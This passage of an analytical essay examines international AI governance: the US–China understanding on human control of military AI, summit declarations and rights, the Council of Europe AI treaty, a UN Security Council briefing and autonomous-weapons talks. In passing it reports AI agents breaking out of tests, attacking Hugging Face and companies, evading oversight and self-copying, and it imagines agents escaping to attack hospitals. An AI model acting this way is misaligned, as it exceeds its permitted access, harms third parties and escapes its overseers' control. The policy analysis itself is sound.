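In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He described the agreement both as humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as AI not acting alone in "major military actions". Warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may be too slow. The first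 version might forbid these guns and drones that pick their own targets, while the second would probably allow both.

The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the state news agency, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal, but says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The public evidence for an agreement on military AI is therefore mainly Bessent's interview. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

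An agreement on the stricter version would also conflict with American policy from earlier in the year, when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons. A change in the Pentagon's rules would be good evidence that Shenzhen mattered. Neither government appears to have announced such a change.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes, a minor outlet, still described it as upcoming. Officials may count the conversation in Shenzhen, or meetings around it, as the promised exchange, but by early December neither government seems to have published an agenda, a list of participants or results for a separate session. The only result reported from November is the understanding on human control, and there is no public sign that either side has shared its testing methods.

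The two countries continued to compete during the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

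### Why the two governments started talking

The public disclosures of the 2026 AI incidents came too late to have prompted the planned dialogue between the United States and China. Reuters first reported the plan on 21 July (Asia Times, 2026), the same day OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure. Talks like these take more than a day to arrange. Officials may have learned of the incidents earlier, though, and they already knew what the Mythos models could do.

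The incidents probably influenced what the two sides agreed to. After models had broken into real companies, both had an obvious reason to want a channel for AI accidents, and the September warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic made the channel easier to explain to the public. The Geneva talks in 2024, held before any such break-in, produced no comparable channel.

Security framing also doesn't explain the timing well. American officials had spoken of an AI contest with China since at least 2021, and Trump made AI "dominance" official policy by executive order in January 2025, more than a year before the talks. Chinese commentators in Asia Times said, in effect, that the rivalry itself led to the talks. In their account, Washington asked for a dialogue because it feared falling behind, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that July. This explanation flatters China,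 and partnerships mostly with developing countries are weak evidence of who has the better models.

Trade best explains the timing of the AI talks, which began inside the trade consultations. Bessent, who handles much of the economic bargaining, also negotiated the incident channel. AI is seventh of the eight results on China's list from September, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The wider package included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of stability in May as an effort to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. A government with those aims can use a dialogue on AI to keep the relationship calm while giving up little.

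However, nobody has shown that either side exchanged a concession on AI for one on trade. Bessent may have led the AI talks simply because he was already meeting Chinese officials regularly. Better trade relations probably brought the two governments to the talks, and fear of accidents gave them something to discuss. Their rivalry then kept chips and limits on development out of the agreement. Security framing seems to have kept the talks small but did not prevent them, contrary to a strong version of Sears's theory.

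If trade did make the talks possible, a dispute unrelated to AI could end them. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Xi again warned in Shenzhen that mishandling Taiwan could seriously disrupt relations. The tariff truce remains unsettled. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

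### What real cooperation would look like

The two governments have so far agreed to talk, to set up a channel, and to follow practices that each says it already favours. A commitment that requires one of them to give something up would be stronger evidence of cooperation. For example, they could name a class of autonomous weapons that neither will deploy, or limit how far AI systems may carry out AI research without people. The extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants would probably require such a limit on AI research. At the least, both governments should publish the same text, as they nearly did in Lima. They haven't done this for the understanding on military AI.

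The United States and China would also need ways to check each other's compliance. The Shenzhen understanding is a hard place to start because a drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without. Model testing would be easier. American and Chinese researchers could download the same openly released model, test it separately for dangerous abilities and compare results. Neither side would have to reveal its best systems, and each would learn whether the other's testers were competent and honest. This would build some of the expertise that a later agreement would need, though it wouldn't verify a limit on secret projects.

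An accident will show whether the incident channel works. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape from a test and begin attacking American hospitals. If Beijing calls within an hour, the hospitals can disconnect their systems and Washington has less reason to think the attack is deliberate. But by calling, Beijing would admit fault and might reveal what the agents can do and which software flaws they are using. The American government would face the same choice if the agents were American.

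Earlier crisis lines have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to reduce the risk of a clash. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If one country promptly warned the other about an AI accident and the other then showed restraint, that would therefore be much better evidence than the channel's existence.

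A government also has to know about an accident before it can warn another government. OpenAI staff noticed an agent using the internet about two months before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report such incidents promptly, so the US government might learn of an accident at an American company too late to warn China.

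## What happens to rights in wider international negotiations?

The September agreement between the United States and China does not mention rights in its passage on AI. Most wider international texts do mention them, but few oblige anyone to protect them. Four summits since 2023 have each ended with a joint text. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, outlines Britain's proposal for another agreement, the "Manchester Compact".

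| Text | What it would protect | Main threat | What it says about rights | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | The public in every country | Misuse or loss of control of frontier models | Human rights are among many concerns to address | No |
| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement (2024) | The public and democratic values | Models that help people make weapons or that evade human oversight | Protecting human rights and privacy is one of the aims | No |
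| Paris statement (2025) | "People and the planet" | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use | AI should be "human rights based" | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Countries that might miss the benefits of AI | Unequal access | No specific commitment | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | All countries, in non-military matters | Left open for the panel to assess | Human rights are one of the Dialogue's topics | No |
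| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | AI that interferes with them | Requires remedies, safeguards and risk assessment | Yes, for countries that ratify it |
| Manchester Compact (proposed 2026) | Human control of AI | AI that improves itself without human direction, and "bad actors" | No mention in the proposal | Not settled |

At four international AI summits between 2023 and 2026, stronger warnings of danger did not necessarily leave less room for rights. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed in November 2023, warned of "catastrophic" harm and listed human rights among many concerns, including fairness, privacy and bias. Six months later in Seoul, ministers described the dangers in more detail, including models that copy themselves without permission. The leaders' declaration from the same summit said more about rights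 than Bletchley had, making their protection one of the purposes of cooperation. The New Delhi text of February 2026 said the least about rights of the four summits, and it was mainly about access to AI rather than danger.

But the summits differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test. Each host chose the theme and led the drafting. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, which probably made it easier to include democratic values in the Seoul text. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and a text with that many endorsements tends to leave out whatever some governments dislike. To find out why the wording changed, a researcher would need the successive drafts and the objections to each, which governments rarely publish.

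### The two refusals in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 offers a little more evidence about motives, because one of the two governments that refused to sign its final statement gave a reason. France and India chaired the meeting. The statement called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and for attention to jobs, energy use and market concentration. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain did not.

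The American government published no detailed explanation for its refusal. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that American AI would stay free of "ideological bias", and that countries should be wary of technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The statement's full title included the words "inclusive and sustainable". In his first weeks back in office, President Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and begun withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement, so his administration probably disliked both words. Vance's speech is consistent with a refusal on any of these grounds.

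Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, said that it agreed with much of the text, but a government spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". People who feared for human survival also thought that the Paris summit had neglected the dangers, and Dario Amodei called it a missed opportunity. Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which was consistent with its complaint about national security.

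Rights language does not seem to be why Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. Five months earlier, Britain had signed the Council of Europe's treaty, which says far more about rights and would bind Britain if it ratified.

The stated reason is also hard to reconcile with Britain's endorsement a year later of the New Delhi declaration, which contains very little on national security. The United States endorsed it too. This gives some support to critics who suspected in 2025 that Britain was following Washington. An unnamed Labour MP voiced that suspicion to reporters at the time, though the prime minister's spokesman denied knowing the American position. The support is weak, because the two texts differ in other ways and a government can change its mind in a year.

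The United States still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The declaration relied on voluntary measures, so he could endorse it without conceding anything.

### Who the Council of Europe treaty covers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only text in the table that creates legal duties. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. They finished in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature that September.

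The treaty's scope caused more trouble than most of its substance. A country that joins must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights. It must also ensure that people can get enough information to challenge a decision that seriously affects their rights, and that they have an effective remedy. It must assess risks before and during use, and consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses. The Dutch parents accused of benefit fraud lacked most of these protections when they needed them.

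The negotiators argued over whether the same duties should cover private companies. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, wanted the treaty to bind public bodies and let each country decide about companies. Several other non-European governments supported this position. Binding companies would have been awkward for the US government because Congress had passed no general law on AI. The European Commission resisted a full exemption, since the EU was about to regulate companies anyway and would gain if other countries had to do the same.

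Under the compromise, the treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a country must "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's own principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". If a hiring program rejects a woman because of her age, the treaty covers her when a city government was using the program, but when a supermarket was using it, her protection depends on what her country declared. In some countries, "other appropriate measures" might turn out to be guidance that supermarkets can ignore. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty did not treat public and private bodies equally.

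The other dispute was about national security. Many governments wanted the treaty to exclude it altogether, and EU governments had just secured a broad exclusion in the AI Act. About a hundred civil society organisations and academics asked the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for companies and for national security. In the final text, a country is "not required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

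This exemption is slightly better for rights than a bare exclusion. An intelligence service that uses AI to choose whom to watch has none of the treaty's duties, such as assessing risks or giving people the means to challenge a decision. But its government can't cite the treaty as permission to violate rights, because the exemption states that other human rights law still applies. In Europe, a court can rule against a government that breaks that law. In the United States, people can't rely directly on the main human rights covenant in court, so this condition protects them much less.

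The treaty also exempts research on AI systems that nobody can yet use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a lawyer would have to show that breaking into a company's computers interfered with somebody's rights for the treaty to apply. That seems possible if the models reached personal data, but harder if they reached only code.

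The negotiations were partly closed. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the drafting had moved to a group open only to governments that might join the treaty. It said the United States had requested this because it did not want its positions made public. Campaigners could still attend the full meetings, but not the sessions where the hard bargaining took place. Outsiders can see from the early drafts and the final text that the duties on companies became weaker, but it is much harder for them to tell who traded what for that change.

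Alarm about advanced AI probably caused neither dispute. The security exemption follows the same long-standing practice as the one in the AI Act, and the dispute over companies was mainly about commerce and domestic law.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. The signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. However, the United States signed under President Biden, and the administration that followed his is unlikely to ask the Senate for approval.

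### The Security Council and the rest of the UN

The UN General Assembly chose a looser arrangement than a treaty. In August 2025 it created a panel of 40 scientists who report on the risks and benefits of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss the panel's findings. Newswav's *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms* reports that experts called this "a symbolic triumph", but neither body can make rules, and both are limited to non-military matters. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientists by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

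The Security Council, which can impose binding obligations, met on 23 September 2026 to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on those risks. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, argued that the subject was part of the Council's work on peace and security because AI spreads expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). CADE Project's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that at an earlier session on AI, in September 2025, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned about existential threats and called for a treaty on autonomous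 weapons by 2026.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, briefed the Council. Amodei and Delangue spoke by video, as a French official had told The Brussels Times they would (*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026).

No Chinese company seems to have spoken. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that both companies would brief the Council, but accounts of the meeting name only the other four speakers. The Chinese companies' absence mattered because much of the discussion was about whether rival developers could slow down together, and all the executives taking part ran American companies. None of the four speakers represented a human rights organisation or people harmed by AI.

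Bengio made the strongest case for action. He said that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human", and he rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, telling the ambassadors that "the race is not a law of nature." The executives' proposals were more modest. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted rapid incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building ways to verify compliance.

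Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked in July, disagreed about the framing. He said that fear and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. He saw the biggest risk as the "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done. Hugging Face makes its money from openly shared AI, so openness benefits him commercially, but he also had to investigate the attack before its source identified itself.

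The governments mostly repeated positions they already held. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua reported that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and attacked "digital hegemony". That article may combine two events, since its list of speakers doesn't match those in the other reports, but the remarks are close to what Chinese officials say elsewhere.

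The Security Council's debate on AIDS in January 2000 led to a resolution that July. No resolution on AI seems to have followed the September briefing, and given its current position, the United States would probably veto one that created new controls.

States without a leading AI industry worried that others would write the rules and keep the technology. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He also warned against another arms race, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

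Similar complaints came up in the General Assembly that week, where 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects some of these statements. Barbados said that every state should help shape the rules. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa pointed out that the industry depends on African minerals. Nigeria's vice president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance.

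Nearly all of these are claims by governments on behalf of governments. Giving Barbados a say in the rules does not directly help a Barbadian who is wrongly assessed by an official program, and a government that demands equality abroad may deny it at home. But affordable access to AI in medicine or teaching bears on health and education, which are human rights in international law. Speakers from poorer countries were often talking about these rights, while European campaigners tend to mean privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing by "rights".

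A smaller group of governments wants to act faster on the dangers of AI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and possibly a new international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported it at launch.

The UN has a separate body for rights, the Human Rights Council in Geneva, which adopted its detailed resolution on AI two weeks after the Security Council briefing. This division of labour resembles the one Peter Kyle used to defend dropping bias from the British institute. It has a similar weakness, because the Security Council, where the dangers of AI are discussed, can order states to act, while the Human Rights Council can only urge them to. The arrangement long predates AI, and nothing governments said in September changed it.

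### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to agree on a compact with four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays away from "bad actors".

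None of the four mentions rights, discrimination or a remedy for people harmed by AI, though two of them would still help. If the Dutch tax authorities had let independent experts examine their model, someone might have noticed sooner that it scored people on nationality. But an expert who checks only whether people can control a system may approve one that carries out an official's unjust instructions.

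The announcement mentions a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. Burnham thinks AI tools probably made the attack possible. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the department's own analysis had found differences by age, disability and nationality in whom its fraud-detection program selected for investigation. Both the attack and the program could harm people who claim benefits. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation of the attack, but the announcement does not mention the program.

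So far the Compact is a press release with four short paragraphs of principles, and negotiators could add rights later. The G20's membership makes that difficult, because it includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, as well as an American government that associates work on bias with censorship. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. If so, Burnham has a reason to limit the text to dangers that every member fears, though he has not said this is why rights are missing.

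The order in which Britain plans to act could matter more than the wording. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for such a law, with an effective remedy for people whom AI harms. Those people may now have to wait for that remedy until 20 governments agree on a text on a different subject. This is about the nearest thing to displacement in the international record, but a government in no hurry to regulate could have found another reason to wait.

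### Landmines, nuclear weapons and killer robots

Campaigners have sometimes taken an issue that governments treated as a matter of national security and presented it as a matter of harm to people, a method called humanitarian disarmament. Rights advocates fear the reverse is happening to AI. The method has produced two treaties whose results are now fairly clear.

For most of the twentieth century, governments judged anti-personnel landmines by whether they slowed an enemy and protected a position. In 1992 six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They talked about farmers and children who lost legs years after a war had ended, and brought survivors to the meetings. In securitisation theory's terms, they changed the referent object (what is to be protected) from the state to the civilian. The military argument was also addressed. In 1996 the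 International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of past wars, written by a retired military officer, which concluded that mines had been less useful to armies than people assumed.

Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering. CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and in 1996 they agreed only to new restrictions, not a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a full ban. They negotiated outside the CCW and were ready to vote if they could not all agree. When the United States asked for an exception for Korea, the others refused. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

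The ban still changed what armies did. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, and the United States almost stopped using anti-personnel mines even though it had not joined the treaty. Casualties later rose again with new wars. In 2025, national security concerns led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, to decide to leave the treaty because they wanted mines for their own defence. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

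Campaigners used the same method against nuclear weapons. Three conferences in 2013 and 2014 examined what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and food supplies, with little discussion of deterrence. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning the weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and none has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Supporters hope it will slowly make the weapons shameful to own, as happened to some extent with mines, but there is little sign of that among the states that have them.

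The contrast suggests that a new framing can lead to a treaty without the great powers, but changes how they act only when the weapon is worth little to them. President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons also fits this pattern.

The closest AI example is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The first big international debate about them took place at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, where Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, said that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies and asked states to pause development. Later that year governments moved the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This brought in the countries that build the weapons, but it also narrowed the discussion, because the CCW deals with armed conflict and would not cover a police force that used an armed robot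 against its own citizens.

Thirteen years of talks followed. The Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Many governments came to support a similar two-part approach. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. That majority would have been enough for the Ottawa method, but the Geneva talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

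On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat, a news site, reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that the conference left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Two days before the decision, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen. Their talks may have made agreement in Geneva easier, but the conference was scheduled long before them, and nobody has shown a connection.

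Campaigners can fairly count this as progress, since for years the CCW could agree only to keep talking. They also have a good precedent in anti-personnel mines, which kill without anyone deciding to at that moment and which most of the world has banned. But their task is harder in other respects. Landmines had maimed thousands of identifiable people before the campaign against them began, whereas it is often impossible to tell from a wrecked building whether a human or a program chose the target. Mines were also old and cheap, while the major powers expect autonomous weapons to be decisive. Ukraine and Russia have both been adding autonomy to their drones because jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

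If the experts produce a text in 2028, the CCW will still need consensus to adopt it, so the United States or Russia could insist on voluntary language. Governments that want a ban would then have to choose between accepting that language and negotiating a stronger treaty outside the CCW that neither country will sign.
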